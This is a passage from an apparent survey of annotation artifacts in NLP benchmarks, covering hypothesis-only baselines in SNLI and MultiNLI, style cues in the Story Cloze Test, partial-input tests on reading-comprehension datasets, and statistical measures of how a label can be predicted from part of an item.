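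The gains on the recast datasets have other causes. Hypotheses in SPR say that participants in an event have certain properties, as in "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label those two without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, and not strictly a wrong way to understand language. In FN+, a program had replaced single words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced gibberish like "That is the way the system creations". Grammatical sentences made up 88% of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed, but only 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

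Later attempts to replace label-first writing had mixed results. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), some workers edited existing sentences, which largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without creating a strong new one. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania and Chen, 2020) used programs to pair up sentences so that workers only had to label them. For the same amount of worker time, none of these datasets trained better models than label-first writing did, either for other NLI data or for other tasks. A method that leaves cues can therefore still be the best available way to produce training data, though using the same data as a test is harder to defend.

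### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to sort the test items. They called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and hard if it hadn't. Then they trained three leading NLI models on whole items and scored them on each group. ESIM scored 85.8% on SNLI's full test set, 92.6% on the easy items and 71.3% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on the MultiNLI genres ESIM had trained on, where it scored 86.2% on the easy items and 59.3% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models owe most of their success to the easy items and rely heavily on artifacts.

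The first conclusion follows from the scores, but the second is less certain. The hard items are those where fastText's cues lead to the wrong label, so a model that used only those cues would get almost all of them wrong. ESIM got 71% of them right, so it must have used the premise a good deal, unless it found cues that fastText missed. The hard group probably also contains a disproportionate number of ambiguous and mislabelled items, which are difficult for any solver. Gururangan and colleagues give no human score for the two groups, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from these items.

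Liu and colleagues sorted items more strictly, calling an item easy only if every strongly predictive phrase in its hypothesis pointed to the gold label, and hard only if every one pointed to a different label. In one hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat while people watch. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", and the gold label is entailment. The word "no" points to contradiction and "his way" points to neutral. The gold label is doubtful, since a bare chest may have hair on it.

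On SNLI items sorted like this, InferSent scored 97.2% on the easy group and 58.9% on the hard one. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. It scored 82.7% on Gururangan and colleagues' original hard items, which suggests that stronger models relied less on the cues, though a large gap between easy and hard items remained.

Deleting the easy items and training on the rest can backfire, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailments and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Models can also learn true things from many easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. Liu and colleagues deleted every training item with a phrase that predicted its label at least 70% of the time, which left 44% of SNLI's training set. ESIM's accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 68.8% on hard items and fell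 from about 98% to 88% on easy ones. It still did better on hard items than after a random cut of the same size, when it scored 64.2%.

### Whether full-input models use the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains cues, but not that a model trained on both sentences relies on them, because that is a different model. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A student who sees only half of each problem has to use the giveaways, but one who sees the whole problem may still learn to solve it properly.

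To test whether models used the premise, two researchers took SNLI items that a simple model could already label correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by treating the text as a bag of words and short phrases. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis the same. A model that ignores the premise would still give the old label, which is now wrong. For example, one hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has the girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. One researcher edited the items and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78.

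A full-input RoBERTa model, which scored 91% on ordinary SNLI items, got about 73% of the 300 edited ones right. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but 42% for neutral to entailment, so Srikanth and Rudinger overstated its performance when they said it was consistently above 70%. A bag-of-words model also given both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, but not reliably enough to overcome the cues every time. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are warning signs and not proof.

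Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* so that they could apply it to ten datasets. Their test takes the items that a model has labeled as entailments or contradictions and replaces each premise with one from another item chosen at random. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis ("The dog barked" and "The other men were shuffled around"), so the answer should change to neutral. A model's attentiveness is the percentage of its answers that do change.

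Attentiveness varied by dataset. On RTE, a small NLI dataset whose hypotheses reveal little about the label, every model was at least 97% attentive. On MultiNLI, attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82%, so even the best model kept about one in five of its answers after the evidence for them was removed. But the strength of a dataset's cues didn't determine how attentive models were. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, were about 98% attentive or better, even though partial-input models do very well on it.

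Elazar and colleagues present their conclusion as more nuanced than Srikanth and Rudinger's, but their measurements are very close. Both teams tested the base version of RoBERTa, which got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right and was 73% attentive on MultiNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasize the 73%, while Elazar and colleagues emphasize the other 27%. The tests also differ slightly. An edited premise gives the model positive evidence for a new label, while a random premise removes the evidence. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it used cues as a default whenever the premise was uninformative.

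A model that only checked whether the two sentences shared words would do well on the random-premise test, because random pairs share few words. The test also didn't work on SNLI, where only 70% of a hand-checked sample of random pairs were neutral. SNLI's captions often describe men, women and dogs, and its convention is to treat both sentences as descriptions of one photograph, which makes many unrelated pairs contradictions.

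Inattentiveness was fairly easy to train away. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences labeled neutral to MultiNLI's training data, the attentiveness of one model, T5-large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Ordinary accuracy therefore did not indicate whether the model would detect that a premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. The two measures also diverged in GPT-3, which learned the task from examples in its prompt. With more examples, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose, but its attentiveness fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three of each label.

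### Cues in hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write test items. Proebsting and Poliak gave several models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with captions from about a third of the training set. They checked the labels of 300 pairs from each writer by hand and trained a BERT classifier on each writer's hypotheses alone.

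| Writer | Labels that Proebsting and Poliak agreed with | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |

Of the four datasets, the one generated by GPT-4 had the most accurate labels, but nearly all of those labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Anyone who chose among the datasets by checking the labels would have picked the one with the strongest cues.

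The models used much the same formulas as the workers, but with less variety. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4's entailment was "People are outdoors" and its contradiction was "Two women are swimming in a pool." The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of GPT-4-written hypotheses, which has only about 45,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's own. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that a simple classifier limited to the ten most informative words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model-written dataset, but on SNLI barely beat always choosing the most common label.

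Some cues came from the examples in the prompt. "There", the first word of the example entailment, occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's training hypotheses, and 99% of those occurrences are in entailments. "Sitting" and "couch", from the example contradiction, are cues for contradiction in the same data.

These models date from 2023. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran a similar small-scale experiment with newer ones, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. When the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and saw examples from it, a classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses correctly labeled 65.5% of the new ones, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. When the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, the figure dropped to 41.9%. Explicit instructions can evidently remove much of the problem, at least for cues already identified.

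### What large language models do without the premise

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote these items to find out whether current language models still exploit MultiNLI's cues. They tested eight models, none of which they trained on the dataset, and measured the share of above-chance performance that survives when part of the input is missing:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

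Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on whole items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on damaged items, and $c$ is the score expected by chance. Models tend towards giving the same answer to every damaged item, so the scores include a correction for this where possible.

Given only the hypothesis, the six models with a corrected score kept between 17% and 39% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 32B kept the most. It scores about 89% on items that include the premise, so keeping 39% means roughly 55% accuracy without it, about the same as a classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses.

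That number doesn't isolate the effect of MultiNLI's cues. The same six models kept between 15% and 37% on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose builders asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, partly to get rid of such cues. Three of the six kept more on ANLI than on MultiNLI. Many of ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia, so a model may sometimes be able to judge the hypothesis using facts learned in training.

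Deleting every noun from both sentences separated MultiNLI from ANLI much better. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception and kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. A person often can't label a pair of sentences without nouns, but deleting the nouns leaves words such as "not", "never" and "because" in place.

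MultiNLI has been on the web since 2017, so the models might have recognised its items even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ruled this out by taking the premises of their new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the 168 items in MultiNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the 148 without its cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes the negations, all seven models tested kept less on the MultiNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Memorisation wouldn't produce that reversal. The two sets do differ in other ways, since the cue-free hypotheses are longer, and a single volunteer checked most of the items.

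On intact items without cues, the eight models scored between 93% and 98%. Unlike ESIM in 2018, they could evidently draw the inferences without help from the wording. They still picked up cues when there were any, but they scored only slightly higher on intact MultiNLI-style items, at 98% to 100%.

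## Reading and story tests that passed human checks

The Story Cloze Test had much stricter checks than SNLI or MultiNLI, where nearly every checked pair got a gold label. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only 28% of the items their workers wrote. They were also wary of shortcuts because one had undermined the test they wanted to replace. In that test, a system had to guess the missing event in a chain such as "X threw, pulled X, told X", and guessing the most frequent events (for example, "X said") was very hard to beat.

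### Building the Story Cloze Test

Crowd workers wrote roughly 50,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. Mostafazadeh and colleagues took 13,500 of these, removed the last sentence, and had a worker who had passed a qualification test write a right and a wrong ending for each. Each ending had to involve at least one of the story's characters, and it had to be realistic and sensible on its own. The second rule was meant to exclude endings that are odd whatever comes before them. For instance, "He was mad after he won" is less believable than "He was cheerful after he won", so a solver could choose between them without the story.

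The same worker wrote both endings, which removed another possible shortcut. If some workers had written only right endings and others only wrong ones, a classifier could have learned to tell the workers apart by their writing habits.

The builders then joined each ending to its story, which gave 27,000 complete stories. Three workers rated each one −1, 0 or 1 for whether it made sense as a whole. The builders kept an item only if all three ratings were 1 for the story with the right ending and 0 for the story with the wrong ending. They split the 3,742 remaining items equally into a validation set and a test set.

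People scored 100% on both sets. This was nearly guaranteed because the filter had already removed every item that any rater found doubtful, which is also how Mostafazadeh and colleagues explain the score.

They also tried nine automatic methods. Some picked the ending that shared more words with the story or matched its mood, and others used typical sequences of events learned from news reports. The nine methods chose the right ending between 47.8% and 58.5% of the time on the test set, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the first ending. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that shallow techniques wouldn't work, and that any model that did well would be "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

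One of the nine methods was a partial-input baseline that used only the endings. It counted search-engine hits for the main event in each ending, chose the ending with the more common event, and scored 52.0%. So the builders did check whether the endings alone gave away the answer, but this method could detect only implausible events, which the instructions to writers had already ruled out.

### How style gave the endings away

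Schwartz and colleagues ignored plausibility and looked at style. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence, on three kinds of feature:

- the number of words in the ending
- sequences of one to five words, with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part of speech
- sequences of four characters

The classifier labeled each ending separately and was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The actual test requires one right ending and one wrong one, so when the classifier gave both the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the one with lower confidence. This raised the score to 72.4%. A forced choice is easier because the classifier only has to detect which ending looks more like a wrong one. Cai, Tu and Gimpel reached 72.5% with a neural network that also used only the endings.

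The individual cues were weak. Wrong endings were more likely to start with a name and finish with a common noun, as "Karen hated her roommate" does, but about 55% of all endings started with a name. The right ending for that item, "Karen became good friends with her roommate", has the same pattern, but it also has an adjective, which the classifier counted as evidence for a right ending. "And" and infinitives such as "to leave" were also signs of a right ending. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47, a difference too small to notice when reading.

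Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, found more differences between right and wrong endings. "Not" and its contractions were more common in wrong endings, as was "pizza", perhaps because writers who needed a wrong object chose the first ordinary thing they thought of. Right endings were also more positive on average. A classifier that used only length, sentiment and grammatical complexity scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, while one that used word sequences scored 69.7%. A careful dataset builder who compared a few averages would not have seen how well the endings alone predicted the right answer.

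Using the same writer for both endings didn't help because people write differently when they spoil a story than when they finish it properly. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the two tasks put writers in different states of mind, and point out that deceptive writing also tends to have fewer pronouns and more negative language. They present this as a hypothesis, which their data can't test. They could also distinguish the stories' original endings from the new right endings 68.5% of the time, although both kinds made sense. These endings came from different writers too, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

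### Why the first baselines missed it

None of the nine original methods had learned from labelled right and wrong endings. The official training data contained only complete stories with their original endings, so it had no wrong ones. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained on the validation set, which had only 1,871 pairs but came from the same writing task as the test set.

Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, measured how much this mattered by training a small neural network on endings alone. The network scored 60.8% on the test set when trained on the large story corpus, with endings from other stories as the wrong ones, and 72.6% when trained on the validation set. A borrowed ending is wrong for its new context, but its author wrote it as a proper ending, so it lacks the marks of an ending written to be wrong.

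A third team found the problem while competing in a 2017 contest based on the test. Mihaylov and Frank (2017), in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, reported 72.4% for their best system. When they gave it only the two endings, without the story, it still scored 70.7%, and a version with different word vectors scored 71.7%. They suggested that the annotation process might have introduced a bias.

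The story did carry some usable information. Schwartz and colleagues trained a language model on the story corpus and used it to choose the ending with the higher value of

$$\frac{p(\text{ending} \mid \text{story})}{p(\text{ending})}$$

The ratio is high when the story makes an ending much more likely than it would otherwise be. On its own this method scored 67.7%, and adding it to the style features raised their score from 72.4% to 75.2%, a record at the time. But more context did not always help. Srinivasan and colleagues' network scored 76.5% when given the ending and the last sentence of the story, but 71.6% when given the ending and the whole story, slightly below its score with the ending alone. They were unsure why, but one of their guesses was that the workers had concentrated on the story's last sentence when writing the ending.

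Careful instructions may prevent some of these cues. Schwartz and colleagues also tried their classifier on COPA, an older test of common sense in which a solver chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event. COPA's writers had to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The classifier scored 53.2%, though COPA has only 1,000 items, which may have been too few for it to learn from.

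### Rebuilding the test

Sharma and colleagues, who included two of the original builders, tried to write a new version without the cues. They collected 5,000 new stories and used two methods to get wrong endings. In the first, a worker wrote both endings as before, but had to keep them on the same subject, in a similar tone where possible, and within two words of each other in length. In the second, a worker edited the original ending of a complete story until the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense on its own and be within three words of the original length, and the worker couldn't simply insert "not" before a verb or description.

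Neither method worked well at first. An ending-only classifier that had scored 71.5% on the original test scored 70.9% on endings from the first method and 69.5% on those from the second. Sharma and colleagues then had three workers check each story, again keeping only unanimous cases, and ended up with 3,142 items. These are the scores, in percent, on the old and new test sets:

| | Original test | Rebuilt test |
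|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Best system on the original test | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| People | 100 | 100 |

The best system on the original test used the story's sequence of events, changes in mood and topics, so it seemed to understand something about stories. On the rebuilt test, it did worse than a classifier that never saw the story. If the system had learned from the old endings, part of the drop may only reflect a change in style between those and the new ones. But the new stories were of the same kind and people found them just as easy, so it's hard to believe the system understood much.

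The human score did not help in choosing between the two versions. Sharma and colleagues learned that the rebuilt test still had cues by running an ending-only classifier on it, and they concluded that the classifier's score of 64.4% was still high.

### Datasets that programs built

A solver can also skip part of an item when nobody wrote the item to fit an answer. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested five reading datasets, most of them assembled by a program from existing text or templates.

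They corrupted the data without changing any model's design. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words. If the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among those words. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage and its correct answer with a random question. The model therefore always received input in the usual form, but one part was useless.

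In three of the datasets, the question is a sentence with a word or name missing. The Children's Book Test (CBT) takes 20 consecutive sentences from a book as the passage and removes a word from the 21st. The CNN dataset removes a name from a sentence summarizing a news article. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the opening of one article and uses another article about the same event as the passage. For SQuAD, crowd workers wrote about 100,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a solver answers each one by selecting a phrase from the paragraph.

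| Dataset | Whole item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The first four rows give accuracy in percent. The SQuAD row gives F1, which allows partial credit. If $P$ is the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the official answer, and $R$ is the share of words in the official answer that the model included, then

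$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, if the official answer is "John Elway" and the model selects "quarterback John Elway", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1, and the model earns 0.8 of a point.

CBT offers ten candidate answers, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time, far below the question-only scores. For missing verbs and prepositions, another model did slightly better without the passage (55.7% and 56.9%) than with it (52.5% and 55.2%). This is unsurprising, because a fluent reader can often supply the missing word in "She climbed ___ the ladder". Doing so takes knowledge of English, and no worker had shaped the sentence to fit a label, so the weakness is in the choice of task and is not an annotation artifact.

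The fifth dataset, bAbI, has 20 kinds of puzzle, which a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Passage-only models exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20. On one kind, a question-only model scored 91%, against 93% for a model given the whole item. Kaushik and Lipton speculate that automatically built datasets are especially prone to such flaws because researchers can publish and use them without anyone spending much time looking at the items. Three people had rated every story in the Story Cloze Test, so that explanation can't apply to it.

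SQuAD held up much better, and Kaushik and Lipton called it unusually carefully designed. It shows that crowdsourcing doesn't have to produce items that a model can solve from one part. SQuAD's workers weren't writing true and false versions of anything, so their style couldn't reveal a label. The format also helped. In a multiple-choice test such as RACE, which comes from school examinations, a model without the passage still has a few options to choose from. In SQuAD, it has to find the answer among random words and other questions' answers, so it would score near zero even if the question's wording hinted at the type of answer.

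### Shortcuts that use both the question and the passage

A low score on both of Kaushik and Lipton's tests shows that a solver needs the question and the passage, but not that it has to understand either of them. A model could find the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and select a nearby phrase of the right type, such as a name for a question that begins with "who". This method uses both the question and the passage, so no partial-input baseline would detect it.

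Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, looked for such shortcuts by ending SQuAD paragraphs with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

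A program drafted these sentences. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picked a false answer, "Central Park", from a fixed list and turned the question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and three others removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

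For each question and model, Jia and Liang used whichever of up to five such sentences led to the worst answer. Average F1 across sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For people it fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but that comparison is unfair to them, because marking people on the worst of up to five attempts counts some careless slips. With one added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, 3.4 points below their original score, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a drop of nearly 29 points.

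Models and people also made errors for different reasons. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were more likely to stay correct after the sentence was added when the original paragraph repeated part of the question word for word, as one would expect if they were matching words.

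Training one model on similar added sentences raised its score on them from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new false answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean.

HotpotQA, another crowdsourced dataset, was supposed to make matching harder by requiring two paragraphs. Each question comes with the two paragraphs it is based on and eight distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. A solver is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that only one of the ten paragraphs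 describes an animal. A solver can therefore answer from that paragraph alone, without learning which animal the reserve protects.

Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that handled each paragraph separately and took its answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. This model could not combine facts from two paragraphs, yet it reached an F1 of 67.1. The best system on the public leaderboard, which could combine them, reached 69.8. When they cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, their model still scored 52.1.

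People could also answer many of these questions without one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language processing 200 questions of the bonobo type. Students with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4, and another group missing one of the necessary two scored 82.1. The first score is an ordinary human baseline and suggests that the questions are clear, but it could not show that removing a paragraph would make little difference.

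Min and colleagues sorted 100 of these questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because of weak distractors, as with the bonobos, and 26 contained more detail than a solver needed. For example, a solver asked who founded Kaiser Ventures can ignore the added detail that he became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, because the company had only one founder. Eight more were simple questions that a single sentence could answer, and the last four had faulty or ambiguous answers.

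To test better distractors as a remedy, Min and colleagues chose paragraphs likely to mislead their own model, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it with distractors of the same kind, its score recovered to 60.1. The retrained model still could not combine paragraphs, so most of the questions must still have been answerable without doing so.

### A near-human score on arguments

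*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test about warrants, the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. A solver receives a claim, a reason and two warrants, and picks the warrant that makes the argument work. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

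The arguments came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates, and each went through eight rounds of crowdsourcing. Workers wrote the alternative warrant before the correct one, explaining how the reason could support the opposite claim. Other workers then had to identify which of two reasons the alternative went with, and rated how logical it was. Next, a worker changed the alternative as little as possible to make the correct warrant. In the last round, workers checked that only one of the two warrants fitted the argument, and an expert settled disputed cases. The process yielded 1,970 items from 5,000 comments. People averaged 79.8% on a sample of the items, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%.

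The second writer always turned a wrong warrant into a right one, and the quickest way to reverse a sentence is often to add "not". This is probably how "not" became a cue, even though the two warrants in each pair were deliberately similar.

BERT's best run scored 77% on the test, less than three points below the average person. This surprised Niven and Kao (2019, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*), because the test seemed to require world knowledge that nobody had given the model. When they trained BERT again on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%.

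They also measured how useful each word was as a cue. A word can help only if it occurs in exactly one of an item's two warrants. The share of items where this happens is the word's coverage, $\xi$. Its productivity, $\pi$, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the correct one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% across the whole dataset. A solver who chose the warrant with "not" whenever possible, and guessed otherwise, would have an expected accuracy of

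$$\xi\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi) = 0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.5 \times 0.36 \approx 0.57$$

On the test set, where productivity was only 52%, the same strategy would score about 51.5%. So "not", the strongest single word Niven and Kao found, can't explain BERT's 71% by itself. BERT must have combined many cues, and Niven and Kao report that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

They argue that cues account for BERT's entire score. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best run by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two, which together equal the gap between 71% and 77%. This arithmetic is not very convincing, because the extra points could have come from reasoning and the best of 20 runs is a noisy measure.

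Their other experiment is much stronger. For every test item, they added a copy with the claim reversed, so that the other warrant became correct. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and incorrect once, so its wording alone no longer indicates whether it is correct. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the expanded test, and its best run scored 53%.

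Habernal and colleagues had come close to finding the problem before they released the data. A language model that compared only the two warrants scored 61.7% on the development set but exactly 50% on the test set. Like the search-engine baseline for the Story Cloze Test, it had not been trained on labelled items. When they also added reversed copies to the training data, their neural models did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that a solver couldn't succeed just by looking at the words, but it could also have happened because the models had been using cues that the reversed copies cancelled out.

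## Why a cue spread across a dataset cannot be seen in one item

All five people who labelled the SNLI pair correctly agreed that "The man is sleeping" contradicts the sentence about the man inspecting a uniform. The problem is that SNLI's writers often used "sleeping" to create contradictions in other pairs too, which someone reading only this pair cannot know. Gururangan and colleagues call artifacts "a problem with the sample distribution", meaning the mix of examples the writers produced. They therefore suggested that balancing the cues across the three labels might work better than trying to eliminate them.

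### What agreement and shortcuts depend on

For a premise $p$ and a hypothesis $h$, let $q_k(p,h)$ be the share of people who would choose label $k$ after reading both. Two people picked at random will give the pair the same label with probability $\sum_k q_k(p,h)^2$. A dataset's observed agreement is roughly the average of this probability over all its pairs, so it depends on how clear the pairs are to people who read both the premise and the hypothesis.

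A hypothesis-only model has to work with the probability of a label given the hypothesis alone, which is an average over the premises that could come with it:

$$P(y \mid h) = \sum_p P(y \mid p, h)\, P(p \mid h)$$

Validators check $P(y \mid p,h)$, the label given both the premise and the hypothesis. How well the hypothesis alone predicts the label also depends on $P(p \mid h)$, how often the hypothesis appears with each premise, which comes from the writers' habits. If writers nearly always use "The man is sleeping" for captions about men who are awake, $P(\text{contradiction} \mid h)$ will be close to 1 for that hypothesis, even though every label is correct. A validator can't detect this from a single pair, because one pair doesn't show how often the hypothesis appears with other premises.

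Validator agreement and the strength of the shortcut can therefore change independently. Adding punctuation that tracks the label to SNLI's hypotheses, as in the earlier example, would create a cue without changing how often validators agree. Making the premises vaguer, while keeping every hypothesis and majority label the same, would make validators disagree more often without changing a hypothesis-only model's score.

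*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts any label $y$ and attribute $a$ as a data artifact if $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. An item can meet every standard a validator applies and still contribute to such an artifact.

### Two imaginary datasets

Suppose two sets each contain 300 valid pairs, 100 per label, and "sleeping" is the only word that could help a solver who sees just the hypothesis.

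| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments with "sleeping" | 10 | 1 |
| Neutral pairs with "sleeping" | 10 | 1 |
| Contradictions with "sleeping" | 10 | 30 |
| Best score using that word alone | 100 of 300 (33.3%) | 129 of 300 (43%) |

In set A, "The man is sleeping" might follow a caption about a man snoring in a hammock (entailment), a man lying on a beach with a hat over his face (neutral), or a man painting a fence (contradiction). The word "sleeping" doesn't help predict the label, so any guess based on it is right a third of the time.

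In set B, the best rule is to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, which is right for 30 of 32 pairs. For the other 268 pairs, the best rule is to always answer "entailment" or always answer "neutral". Either choice is right for 99 pairs, which brings the total to 129 correct answers.

If people find the pairs equally clear, observed agreement is the same in both sets. Chance agreement is also the same, because the labels are equally common, so kappa is the same too. A validator who reads the pair about the man painting the fence can't tell which set it came from, because it could belong to either. The pair is weak evidence for set B, where contradictions with "sleeping" are three times as common, but only someone who already suspected that word would treat it as evidence. Five randomly drawn "sleeping" pairs that were all contradictions would be much stronger evidence, favouring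 set B by more than 100 to 1.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, provide a way to measure this difference for a single item. They train one model on the input and another on a blank input, and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

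Here $g'$ is the model that receives the input $x$, $g$ is the model that receives no input, and the result is in bits. For a model that detects only whether "sleeping" is present, the result for the pair about the man painting the fence in set B is $\log_2(30/32) - \log_2(1/3)$, or about 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 bits for three equally common labels. In set A, the result for the same pair is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same point with the review "That was great!", which could come from a dataset of restaurant reviews or movie reviews but would probably not be equally easy in both.

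On SNLI with BERT, the measure gave an average of 0.55 to 0.59 bits for the hypothesis alone, depending on the label, and 1.06 to 1.31 bits for the whole pair. The hypothesis therefore supplied about half as much usable information as the two sentences together. The premise alone supplied almost none.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that people agreed less on items with little usable information. Agreement and ease can vary independently in principle, but in real data they tend to rise and fall together.

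### A statistical test for cues

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single feature should carry any information about the label in a real test of language understanding, and it builds a theory of artifacts on this strict assumption. A feature is usually the presence of a word. The main example is "amazing" in a movie review. It makes a positive review more likely, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader wouldn't judge the review by that word alone. The paper calls a task that meets this assumption a competency problem. With two labels, the assumption means that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$.

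To see what happens when people write the data, they model biased writing as rejection sampling. A writer draws an example from an ideal, unbiased source. If it contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the writer throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Of the examples with "amazing", half are positive and the writer keeps them all. The other half are negative, and the writer keeps a fraction $1-r$ of them. The share of positive labels among the examples that remain is

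$$p_b(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

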